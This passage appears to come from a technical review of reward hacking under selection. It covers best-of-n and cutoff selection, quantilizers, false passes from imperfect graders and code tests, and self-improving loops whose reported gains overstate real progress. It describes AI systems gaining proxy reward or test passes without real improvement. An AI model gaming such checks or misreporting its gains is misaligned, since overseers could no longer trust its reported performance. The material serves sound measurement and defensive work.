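Here p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, so pM is roughly the number of comparisons relevant to it. The first limit reflects how far selection can move the distribution of outputs. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this model, provide no information about any others, so selection can do no better than picking the best relevant answer in the data. If quality is normally distributed, the expected quality of that answer grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of relevant answers in the data.

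For a cutoff, K is log(1/a), so this upper limit stops rising once the acceptance rate a falls below 1/(1 + 2pM). If 1,000 comparisons bear on a prompt, that happens when about one output in 2,000 is accepted. This is only a rough guide, because real reward models generalise to answers they have not seen, sometimes wrongly.

The formula fits the experiments closely, but this is only weak evidence for its exact form. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, and log M explained 99.0%. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the predicted form still explained 95% to 96%.

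These results do not show whether gold reward falls or only flattens under stronger selection. The researchers fitted the highest gold reward each proxy achieved at any n up to 8,192, and that peak would be the same whether gold reward then fell or levelled off.

In the theory, gold reward levels off as selection gets stricter. The proxy that achieves the predicted gain is the best possible estimate of quality given the comparisons, so it gives an unfamiliar answer an average score. Selecting more strictly by such a proxy may not help, but it cannot lower expected quality. The decline in the 2022 experiments required proxies that scored some answers higher than the evidence justified, as the length-based grader does.

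### The point where more selection lowers quality

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the hacking threshold as the strength of selection beyond which true reward falls while the proxy score keeps rising. They describe four possible patterns as selection gets stronger: true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. An imperfect grader therefore does not always have a hacking threshold.

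They also present a theorem that true reward can change direction at most once as selection by best-of-n and similar methods gets stronger. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose an answer is good only if its score is in the lowest 40% or between the top 1% and the top 0.1%. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 41% of the time with one draw, 5% with five, 70% with 250 and under 1% with 5,000, so true reward changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if expected quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, as in the length example.

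One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and a proxy equal to true reward except among its highest scores, where the relation was reversed. As n increased, true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell. When the reversal was confined to the top 5% of responses, a tuned method that selects less strictly achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around n = 50. A group of 50 responses includes at least one from the top 5% in 92% of cases, so best-of-n was nearly always choosing from the range where the proxy was wrong. A cutoff that accepted less than 5% of the responses would always choose from that range.

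A second experiment used 12,600 responses per prompt and small proxies trained on labels from a separate gold model. Some of these proxies showed the same rise and fall, even though no one had built in a reversal. The researchers note that when a proxy disagrees with the gold reward from the start, the best choice is not to select at all.

### What a moderate cutoff guarantees

A developer may not know which outputs will get undeservedly high scores, but the acceptance rate limits how common they can become. Suppose a share h of all outputs is harmful and the cutoff accepts a share a. Harmful outputs then make up at most h/a of the accepted outputs, even if all of them pass. The same reasoning applies to any kind of output, so selection can make it at most 1/a times as common as before.

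| Acceptance rate | Largest possible increase | Harmful share if 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 100 times | At most 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | At most 1 in 10 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 times | Possibly all |

The bound does not depend on how the grader works or how badly it fails. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee because it can make an output at most n times as common.

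*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises Jessica Taylor's design for quantilizers, which uses this idea. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, ranks them by estimated value, and picks one at random from, say, the top tenth. Its expected harm is then at most 10 times that of picking from the whole distribution, or 100 times if it picks from the top hundredth. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher estimated value.

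Demski and Garrabrant apply the bound to overestimation. The average overestimate among accepted outputs is at most the average overestimate among all outputs divided by the acceptance rate. In the length example, the grader overrates answers by 0.017 points on average. At a cutoff of 2, dividing by the acceptance rate of 2.3% gives 0.75, which is exactly the shortfall because every overrated answer passes. The bound is looser with ordinary noise. In the running example, it is 2.5 points at a cutoff of 1.41, while the true shortfall is 1.08.

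This calculation must count only overestimates. A grader whose errors average zero can still greatly overestimate some outputs, because equally large underestimates of others cancel them out in the average. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that quantilizers lose their guarantee if errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, even when the average error is known.

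Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with flawed rewards. In one, the reward was how far to the right a car moved, and a system trained to maximise it stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. By limiting selection, quantilizers prevented the worst failures and outperformed the maximisers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat simple imitation of human demonstrations on only one, so the flawed rewards were not reliably useful.

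To use the bound, a developer needs to know how common harmful outputs are before selection. Finding no harmful outputs in a random sample of 30,000 would give 95% confidence that they occur less than once in 10,000. The check has to use an evaluator that recognises the harm, since one that misses the same harmful outputs as the grader would find none even if the sample contained some.

The guarantee also assumes that the generator stays fixed. Suppose a developer keeps the top-scoring tenth of outputs, trains the model to produce outputs like those, and does this four times. Each round can make a harmful kind of output 10 times as common, so one that started at 1 in 10,000 could account for every output by the end. Reinforcement learning changes the generator continually, so no single acceptance rate limits the total increase. A new prompt can also change what the model produces, and the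 developer then has to estimate the harmful share again.

### Telling the two effects apart

A developer can have a better evaluator re-grade some outputs from across the whole range of scores, including the highest. If the noise is normally distributed, average quality should follow a straight line across that range. If quality falls below a line fitted to ordinary outputs, and the gap widens as scores rise, the grader's rule is probably failing. This pattern alone is not conclusive, because heavy-tailed noise can also produce it.

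Comparing accepted outputs with a random sample gives stronger evidence. If the accepted outputs are reliably worse, the reward's errors cannot be independent of quality. The developer needs to make this comparison at several cutoffs, because selection may still improve outputs at a moderate cutoff.

Two further comparisons help to separate the causes of a bend. One uses a second grader, trained on different data, to score the same outputs. Errors that arose by chance in the first grader's training should mostly disappear, while errors that both graders share will remain until the better evaluator checks them. The other comparison is between accepted and rejected outputs of equal true quality. If errors are independent of everything about an output, the two groups should have the same average length, tone and format. A large difference in length would show that the grader is rewarding length,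 though a grader that favours length equally at every score would also produce this difference.

New labels can help test whether unfamiliar outputs cause the shortfall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* calculates that dividing a reinforcement learning run into k stages and training a new reward model for each raises the final gold reward by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each stage add up. Retraining reduces only the loss in the β term, which the paper attributes mostly to extremal Goodhart. But new labels can also reduce ordinary noise by adding data, so a fair test would train one grader on extra labels for high-scoring outputs and another on the same number of extra labels for ordinary outputs. If the first grader has a much smaller shortfall above the cutoff, unfamiliar outputs were probably the problem.

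*Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on language models for legal reasoning, proposes two statistics for tracking such problems during training. The first is the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of recent outputs, which should stay near 1 if the reward is working well. This correlation doesn't separate the two effects well at a cutoff, because it also drops among accepted outputs when there is only ordinary noise.

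The second statistic, the regret gap, is more useful here. It is the rise in average proxy reward minus a constant times the rise in average true reward, with the constant estimated from the first tenth of training. In the normal model, average proxy reward rises by 1/r points for each point of true reward, so if the early estimate of the constant is 1/r, the gap stays at zero however strict selection becomes. In the length example, ordinary answers give a constant of 1, and the gap reaches about 2.5 points at a cutoff of 3.

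## Imperfect pass-or-fail checks and repeated attempts

Many graders return only a pass or a fail. Examples include a program's test suite, an answer key for maths problems, and a model judge that only approves or rejects. If every output is either right or wrong, a developer who counts each pass as a right answer overstates quality by the share of passes that are wrong. That share is the shortfall in this setting, and it depends on both how often the check errs and how often the model's outputs were right before the check.

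### Why the same check works on easy prompts and fails on hard ones

Let p be the success rate, the share of a model's answers to a prompt that are right. The check passes a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones; f is its false-positive rate. Of all answers, a share pt are right and pass, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. The share of passes that are right, known as precision, is therefore

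precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a check passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. On a prompt that the model solves half the time, 50% of attempts are right and pass, and 2.5% are wrong and pass, so 95% of passes are right. On a prompt that it solves 1% of the time, 1% of attempts are right and pass, but about 5% are wrong and pass, so only 17% of passes are right. The check has the same error rates on both prompts, but the model gives far more wrong answers for each right one on the hard prompt.

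*Odds Law* (2026) states the same relation in terms of odds. A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 20 in this example. Even odds become 20 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only about 1 to 5. If an answer must pass several checks whose errors are independent, each pass multiplies the odds again. A second check like the first would raise precision on the hard prompt from 17% to 80%, and a third to 99%.

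However, judges' errors are rarely independent. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on one model's answers to competition maths problems. A judge picked at random passed 51% of the wrong answers. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 15% of wrong answers would have passed at least six of the eight judges, but a third did. A majority vote over nine calls to randomly picked judges passed 53% of wrong answers, slightly more than a single call. On graduate-level science questions, the same kind of vote passed a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call, so whether more judges help depends on the task.

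### Why retries overcome wrong rejections but not wrong passes

Suppose a system draws new answers to a prompt until one passes, up to a limit of N attempts. Each attempt passes with probability a = pt + (1 − p)f, the acceptance rate, so the chance of getting a pass at all is 1 − (1 − a)ᴺ. Earlier failures have no effect on a fresh attempt at the same prompt, so whichever attempt passes is right with probability pt/a. Multiplying the two gives

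chance of returning a right answer = (1 − (1 − a)ᴺ) × pt/a

More attempts bring the first factor closer to 1. The second factor, the precision, stays the same, so the probability of success can't exceed it.

If the check never passes a wrong answer, the success rate can approach 100% with enough attempts, even if the check rejects many right answers. On the prompt that the model solves 1% of the time, a perfect check needs about 230 attempts for a 90% chance that an answer passes. A check that rejects half of the right answers and all of the wrong ones needs about 460. With the check that passes 5% of wrong answers, the success rate stays at or below 17%, however many attempts the model makes.

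Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove this asymmetry in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. They study models that grade each step of a chain of reasoning, which tend to make the more harmful kind of error, accepting incorrect steps. For example, Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of incorrect ones.

If the check makes no other errors, wrong rejections only add time. Once some wrong answers pass, rejecting half of the right ones halves t/f, which reduces precision as much as doubling the false-positive rate would. In the example, precision on the hard prompt would fall from 17% to 9%.

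Wrong rejections also matter when there are few attempts. In Iyengar's data on agents that fix software bugs, submitting a single attempt unchecked resolved 32.5% of issues. Submitting it only if a judge model rated it at least 50% likely to be correct resolved 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them.

### Fresh attempts let in the hard prompts

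Retrying doesn't change precision for any one prompt, but it does change which prompts the passes come from. The table assumes equal numbers of the two prompts in the example and a system that stops at the first pass. The first three percentage columns are shares of all prompts.

| Attempts allowed | Prompts with a pass | Right answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
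| 1 | 29.2% | 25.5% | 3.7% | 87% |
| 4 | 58.3% | 47.0% | 11.3% | 81% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 52.9% | 28.4% | 65% |
| 64 | 99.0% | 55.9% | 43.2% | 56% |
| No limit | 100% | 56.0% | 44.0% | 56% |

Nearly every easy prompt has a pass within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard prompts, where five in six passes are wrong. A pass is therefore less likely to be right the later it comes. In this example, a pass is right 87% of the time on the first attempt, 45% on the fifth, and 22% on the eighth.

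Success rates can differ this much between real prompts. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged a 27% success rate on 128 competition maths problems but almost never solved 44 of them.

The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If the harm equals the benefit of a right answer, the net benefit in the example peaks at four attempts, even if attempts use no resources. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found similar limits for short programming problems. They used a benchmark's original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to find false passes. When the harm from a false pass was four times the benefit of a right answer, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. When the harm was great enough, the best choice was not to attempt the problems at all.

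They also point out that retries can't always make up for a weaker model. A weaker model will never catch up if its precision is lower than a stronger model's success rate on a single attempt. In their tests, weaker models had lower precision.

Iyengar's later result seems to contradict this. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed the same benchmark's tests rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can hold because strong models write fewer wrong programs. A model that solves 10% of problems with a false-positive rate of 1.5% has a precision of 88%, while one that solves 90% with a false-positive rate of 31% has a precision of 97%. A developer who switches to a better model should still remeasure the false-positive rate, since the old figure may be far too low.

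Stopping at the first good-enough answer saves computation. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, describe a method that samples answers until one's reward-model score reaches a cutoff learned during sampling. It matched the reward of best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer answers. But they measured success by the reward model's own scores, so the comparison could not detect false passes.

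A similar problem arises when a system draws several answers, picks the highest scorer and accepts it if it reaches a fixed cutoff. On a hard prompt, each additional bad answer is another chance for one to pass by luck. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, tested this with a small model that wrote positive continuations of film reviews. Drawing 32 answers per prompt instead of one raised false acceptances from 104 to 210, although average quality improved. A cutoff that rises with the number of answers reduced false acceptances to 63 but slightly lowered average quality.

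### Grading the same output again

A system can also retry by grading the same output again until it passes. Regrading doesn't improve the output and only adds more chances of a lucky error. With normally distributed noise, an output one noise standard deviation below the cutoff passes 16% of the time when graded once and 82% of the time when graded up to ten times.

The harm comes from keeping the most favourable of the ten gradings. If the system averaged them instead, the same output would pass less than 0.1% of the time.

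Suppose the pass-or-fail check has an independent 5% chance of passing a wrong answer each time it grades one. Grading each answer ten times and accepting it if it passes at least once raises the false-positive rate to 40%. Precision then falls from 95% to 71% on the easy prompt and from 17% to 2.5% on the hard one. Ten fresh attempts, each graded once, would leave both precision figures unchanged.

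*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) formally distinguishes repeated checks of the same answer from drawing different answers, which is a form of search. Its theorem about taking a majority vote over independent checks applies only to the first case. The paper also warns that when false answers can sometimes pass, an occasional pass is not enough evidence that a system is capable.

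Some checks make the same error every time. If a set of tests misses a bug, it will usually miss the bug again when rerun on the same program. In this case, repeated runs don't make a lucky pass more likely, but the extra passes provide no new evidence.

### Editing an output until it passes

With editing, the system changes a failed output and submits it again, often using feedback from the check. An edit can correct the mistake, or it can just remove what the check detected and leave the answer wrong. Suppose that after editing, 30% of failed answers are right and pass, and another 20% pass but are still wrong. Then 60% of the edited answers that pass are right. Measuring the check's false-positive rate on unedited answers would not predict this figure, because the calculation doesn't use that rate.

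The limit that a moderate acceptance rate places on harmful outputs also does not apply to editing, because editing can produce outputs that the model would hardly ever have written unprompted. Wahi's revised prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate but not the system's precision, which shows that a score can rise without a matching improvement in quality.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Mining or Synthesis?* when they used edited answers as training data. They gave a model a maths problem, its own failed attempt and the correct final answer, and asked it for a corrected solution. A check that only compares final answers is almost useless here, because the model can copy the answer and make up steps that lead to it.

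They therefore removed the final answer from each edited solution and kept the solution only if the model could reach the right answer from the remaining steps. Without this filter, the accuracy of the model they trained dropped from 22.2% to 21.0%. Even with the filter, some of the edited solutions contained minor logical errors.

### False passes by number of attempts

Rao and colleagues also tested whether passes on later attempts are less trustworthy. They had the model Qwen3-8B answer each maths problem up to eight times and passed any answer that matched the answer key. They then grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get a pass, leaving out those where the first two answers both passed. Three mathematicians with doctorates reviewed 100 passing answers from each group without knowing which group an answer came from. Two model judges reviewed 1,000 from each group.

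| Share of passing answers judged false | 2 attempts | 3 to 4 attempts | 5 to 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 7% | 10% | 13% |

With 100 answers per group, the human figures have a standard error of about 5 points, so the rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance. Both judges' figures show the same upward trend, which supports the idea that late passes come disproportionately from hard problems.

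One judge found about half as many false passes as the human reviewers did, and the other found about a quarter as many. A developer who used either judge to estimate the shortfall would have seriously underestimated it.

The review counted an answer as false if its reasoning was unsound, even if the final result was right. Every answer had matched the key, so many of the false passes were presumably correct results reached by bad arguments. This matters a lot if the answers are used to train a model to reason, but less to someone who only wants the result.

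In another experiment, the correct answer to 20% of the training problems was replaced with 0. The model answered 0 at least once on 4.3% of these problems when given two attempts at each, and on 28.1% when given 16. If every attempt had the same independent chance of producing a 0, the two-attempt rate would imply about 30% for 16 attempts, so chance alone can account for the increase.

However, allowing more attempts produced a more accurate model. After four rounds of training on the corrupted data, accuracy was 19.1% with 16 attempts per problem and 12.7% with two. Extra attempts produce more right answers as well as more false passes, and here the right answers seem to have mattered more.

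### Leaky code tests

Rao and colleagues corrupted the answer key on purpose, but the tests that developers use as rewards already contain errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of such errors in an experiment, having preregistered the main analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained a small coding model by reinforcement learning on 250 short Python tasks. One version earned a reward for passing each task's original tests, about three in number. The other had to pass about 100 additional tests instead.

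About 15% of the programs that passed the original tests, and so earned a reward, failed the additional ones. This share rose only slightly during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last.

A program could fail the additional tests without being wrong. Zhang classified all 2,821 of these false positives under written rules and found that 48% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 60%. In the rest, the additional tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs or a different convention, or ran out of time. By this estimate, about 7% of all rewarded programs were wrong. The 48% figure depends on the rules, and an earlier version gave 69%. In two other model families, the share was 45% and 63%, though the audit for the second was less thorough.

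These errors differ from random noise because a test that misses a bug rewards the same wrong program every time. They were also concentrated in a minority of tasks. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and flagged 77 tasks where some programs passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. During training, 46% of rewarded programs on those tasks were false positives, compared with 2% on the others. A single false-positive rate for the whole set would have been misleading for almost every task. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the false positives.

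The false positives inflated the training reward much more than they harmed the model. The version trained on the original tests earned 8.4 points more reward than the other version, but scored 0.2 points lower on tasks that neither had trained on, which is well within the margin of error. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching new ones. The main experiment covered only 400 training steps on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and there might be more errors to exploit with larger models or longer tasks.

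## Measured inflation when a system keeps every change that scores better

A system can also use a cutoff to choose which changes to make to itself. In a keep-if-better loop, a language model proposes changes to its own instructions, tools or code, and the system adopts each change that scores higher than the current version on a small set of test items. Such loops are already in use. Fortune (2026) describes autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that has an agent run experiments by itself. Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, left it running overnight and reported a 19% performance gain after 37 experiments.

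The cutoff in such a loop is a measured gain of zero, and the noise comes from the limited number of items. Items that both versions get right or both get wrong cancel out, so the measured gain depends only on the items where the versions differ. If two equally good versions differ on 10% of items, the measured gain over n items has a standard deviation of √(0.1/n). That is 7.9 percentage points with 16 items, 4.0 with 64 and 2.0 with 256.

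### Why acceptance inflates the gain

A harmful change passes a cutoff of zero gain only when noise outweighs the harm. In the case described earlier from Hu and Tang, the true effect is −e, where e is the standard deviation of the noise, and the measured effect overstates it by 1.53e on average when the change is accepted. With 64 items, e is about 4 points, so a change that lowers the true score by 4 points shows an average gain of about 2 when it passes.

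The measured gain of an accepted change overstates its true gain by more when the change is worse. The overstatement is only 0.29e for a change that truly raises the score by e, but 2.37e for one that lowers it by 2e. Accepted gains are therefore least trustworthy when most proposals are harmful.

Proposing several changes at once makes it more likely that a harmful one passes by chance. If a loop tries four changes that each lower performance by e, and their errors are independent, at least one passes in half of all rounds. Hu and Tang prove that when all proposals are equally harmful and every round uses fresh items, expected performance drops each round by the harm times the chance of acceptance. In the 64-item example, the system would lose about 2 points a round while logging only gains.

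### The Qwen experiments

Hu and Tang tested such loops on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model rewrote the instruction it then followed. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories (Banking77) and solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). Each starting instruction was a single sentence, such as "Classify the question."

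In each of 20 rounds, the model received the current instruction, a task description and four mistakes, and wrote four rewrites of the instruction. The loop scored the rewrites on the same selection set every round and adopted the best one if its measured gain was above zero. The researchers estimated true accuracy on 600 held-out items.

In exploratory runs, every rewrite was also scored on held-out items. Most first rewrites for TREC beat the one-sentence original. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. The average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points, so the loops were mostly choosing among harmful changes.

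For the main study, the researchers wrote down their hypotheses and design before the first run. They finished the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of the 336 were complete. They took the mistakes shown to the model from a separate pool, so that the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. Each combination in the table had eight runs. The shortfall is the final version's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy, and all figures are in percentage points.

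| Model and task | Shortfall, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The loops' final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. On that task, the 16-item loops' scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

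Using 16 times as many items cut the noise to a quarter and the shortfall on TREC to about a twelfth. This is consistent with the normal model, in which the expected shortfall of the best of several candidates falls by a factor of 4 if the candidates are equally good, and by up to 16 if they differ by much more than the noise.

A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, where there was a lot to gain, but made no clear difference on GSM8K.

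### Predicting the overstatement of one accepted change

Hu and Tang then checked whether the normal model could predict the overstatement of individual accepted changes. They estimated the noise from each loop's own scores and took the typical effects of rewrites from earlier pilot runs. The model applies only to the first round, before the loop has used its selection set to choose anything. The loops accepted 72 changes in that round:

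| Selection items | Observed overstatement | Predicted, given acceptance | Predicted for the best rewrite, accepted or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

At 16 items, a prediction that ignored acceptance would have been 3 points too low. The prediction that included it matched the observed average almost perfectly, but only because large errors cancelled out. For the smaller model on TREC, the observed overstatement was 1.9 points and the prediction 5.9. On Banking77, the figures were 12.9 and 7.0. Each of these averages comes from only four to six accepted changes, and the 95% interval for the overall difference runs from −3.4 to +4.0 points. The prediction gets the rough size of the overstatement right, but a developer could not use it to correct the result of a particular loop.

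### When the current version was lucky

After the system accepts its first change, the current version's score on the selection set is probably too high, because that version was selected for its score. The error in a later measured gain is the error in the new version's score minus the error in the current version's score, so an inflated current score lowers the measured gain of every new version compared with it.

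Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but scored 70% on the selection set by luck. The loop would reject a rewrite that has a true accuracy of 65% and scores 65%, because it looks 5 points worse. The loop still accepts any measured gain above zero, but a rewrite that scores its true accuracy now needs a true gain of more than 10 points to pass. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It blocks harmful rewrites as well as good ones, so it could help or hurt. It is weaker if the rewrites are similar enough to the current instruction to get lucky on the same items.

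The later acceptances fit this account. With 16 items, the measured gains from changes accepted over an already selected version were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 in the model for fresh items. With 64 items, the figures were 1.9 and 3.7. The total shortfall still grew because each new overstatement added to the earlier ones. In the 16-item loops, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in the last ten, after subtracting the starting instruction's own error.

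Hu and Tang could not establish how large the lock-in effect was or whether it made the loops miss any real improvements. In the exploratory runs that scored every rewrite, the share with a measured gain fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in the last ten. The share with a positive held-out effect fell only from 50% to 16%, which suggests that the loops were rejecting good rewrites. But most of those late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error, and may not have been real. The share with a held-out improvement of more than 1.8 points fell from 32% to 2.3%, nearly as steeply as the share with a measured gain.

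Drawing new items every round would remove the current version's inherited luck. The researchers tried this in only one setting, with 64 items and three runs, and it did not help. The loops accepted 33 changes instead of 16, a larger share of them harmful, and the final held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This is weak evidence because the runs with new items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from. Still, the result would be expected if most proposals are harmful and the current version's lucky score keeps some of them out.

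### Stricter acceptance rules

An obvious remedy is to require stronger evidence than any gain above zero. Hu and Tang included three such rules in the preregistered study:

- A McNemar test looks only at items where the two versions differ. It accepts a rewrite if equally good versions would produce such a lopsided result less than 5% of the time.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.
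- A Bayesian rule combines the measured gain with the typical effects of rewrites in pilot runs, and accepts a rewrite if both the resulting estimate and the measured gain are positive.

None of the alternatives beat the simple loop over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended with held-out accuracy 2.1 points lower than the simple loop's, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points lower to 0.1 higher. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower, which could be due to chance.

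The McNemar test did worst where there was most to gain. On 16 items, it needs at least five wins to accept a change, even with no losses. For the smaller model on TREC, it accepted two changes in eight runs, compared with 22 for the simple loop. It lost 7.4 points of held-out gain there and 12.3 points with the larger model. On Banking77, where the simple loop achieved nothing, the test did no harm because it accepted no changes.

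The rules looked better when the researchers replayed single decisions from the exploratory runs with fresh items. With 16 items, accepting any measured gain lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while the Bayesian rule raised it by 0.28. The improvement came mainly from accepting changes in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. More than half of the changes the Bayesian rule accepted were still harmful. A real loop reuses its items, so a current version that scored high by luck may already block some of the changes that a stricter rule would reject.

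*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports a more favourable result for strict rules, using smaller Qwen2.5 models and a selection set of 40 problems. The PACE rule treats acceptance as a betting game, starting with a stake of 1 and betting half its current total on the new version at each item where the versions differ. It accepts the change if the total reaches 20, which happens at most 5% of the time when the change is useless.

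In runs where no large improvement was available, the simple loop accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of these were false passes, meaning they brought no gain on 120 separate problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted less than one change per run and left accuracy about where it started.

The 5% limit applies to each proposal, so a run that tests 100 useless changes could accept five on average. Hu and Tang point out that the limit fails if a loop picks the best of several candidates before testing, or reuses its items from round to round. They saw a similar loss of accuracy in their exploratory runs but not in their preregistered runs. The simple loop clearly accepts many useless changes, but the evidence that these usually make the system worse is much weaker.

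### Checking the total gain on 64 fresh items

Correcting the reported gain was easier than improving the loop. After 19 rounds, Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a 16-item loop uses to score its candidates.

Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loops' own figures overstated the total gain by 10.8 points on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. Scoring on the 64 fresh items removed the average bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points. But the average true gain was only 6.2 points, so 64 items were too few to reliably distinguish a successful run from a useless one. The researchers estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

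Another correction used no new items and instead shrank each accepted gain according to the loop's own estimate of that gain's reliability. This removed most of the average bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points. It undercorrected on some tasks and overcorrected on others because it cannot detect an error that all the candidates share.

### Better starting points and other optimizers

One could object that a one-sentence instruction and an old model make an unrealistic test. The researchers therefore gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, a competent instruction to improve. They also tested two established prompt optimizers with the same model, GEPA and MIPROv2, starting from one-sentence instructions. GEPA rewrites instructions after examining failures, while MIPROv2 searches a fixed pool of proposed instructions. The table gives average gains in percentage points:

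| System and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Held-out gain | Reported gain, 256 items | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items in the selection set, the selection scores greatly overstated the real progress of all three systems. The effect on real progress varied. GEPA did about as well with 16 items as with 256, because on the same evaluation budget the smaller set let it build a pool of 91 candidates instead of 9. MIPROv2, which chose from nearly the same pool either way, gained about twice as much on TREC with the larger set. A small selection set can therefore be reasonable for searching, but its scores can't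 be used to measure how much the search improved the system.

Two studies of more complex agents report similar results. One of them, *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), selected prompts on 24 tasks. On 500 held-out tasks, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24 tasks. The paper attributes the difference to selecting prompts on a small sample with a noisy judge.

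*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied loops that revise an agent's harness (the prompts, tools and control code around a model). The loops used test results from the same 89 computer tasks that the researchers used to measure final performance. Averaged over three models, the revised harness solved 69.7% of tasks in a single attempt, compared with 67.6% for the original. Counting a task as solved if any of five attempts passed gives 79.0%, but most of that apparent improvement came from making more attempts.

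### How fast the cutoff must rise

None of these loops raises its cutoff from round to round, although each round is another chance for a useless change to pass. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) work out how much stricter the cutoff, expressed in standard errors of the measured gain, must become to prevent false passes over a whole run that reuses the same items.

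Until the loop accepts a change, the cutoff has to grow roughly as √(2 ln(tK)), where t is the number of rounds and K is the number of proposals per round. This is about the size of the largest error among tK useless proposals. With four proposals per round, the cutoff would rise slowly enough to be manageable, from 3.0 standard errors at round 20 to 3.7 at round 200 and 4.2 at round 2,000.

Acceptances make the requirement much steeper, because each one reveals something about the selection set. Sun and colleagues prove this with a proposer designed to exploit that information. It attaches a different useless feature to each proposal and records which proposals pass. After P acceptances, it has P features that score well on the selection set by chance. Each is roughly the highest-scoring of Kt/P useless features, so its score is too high by about √(2 ln(Kt/P)) standard errors.

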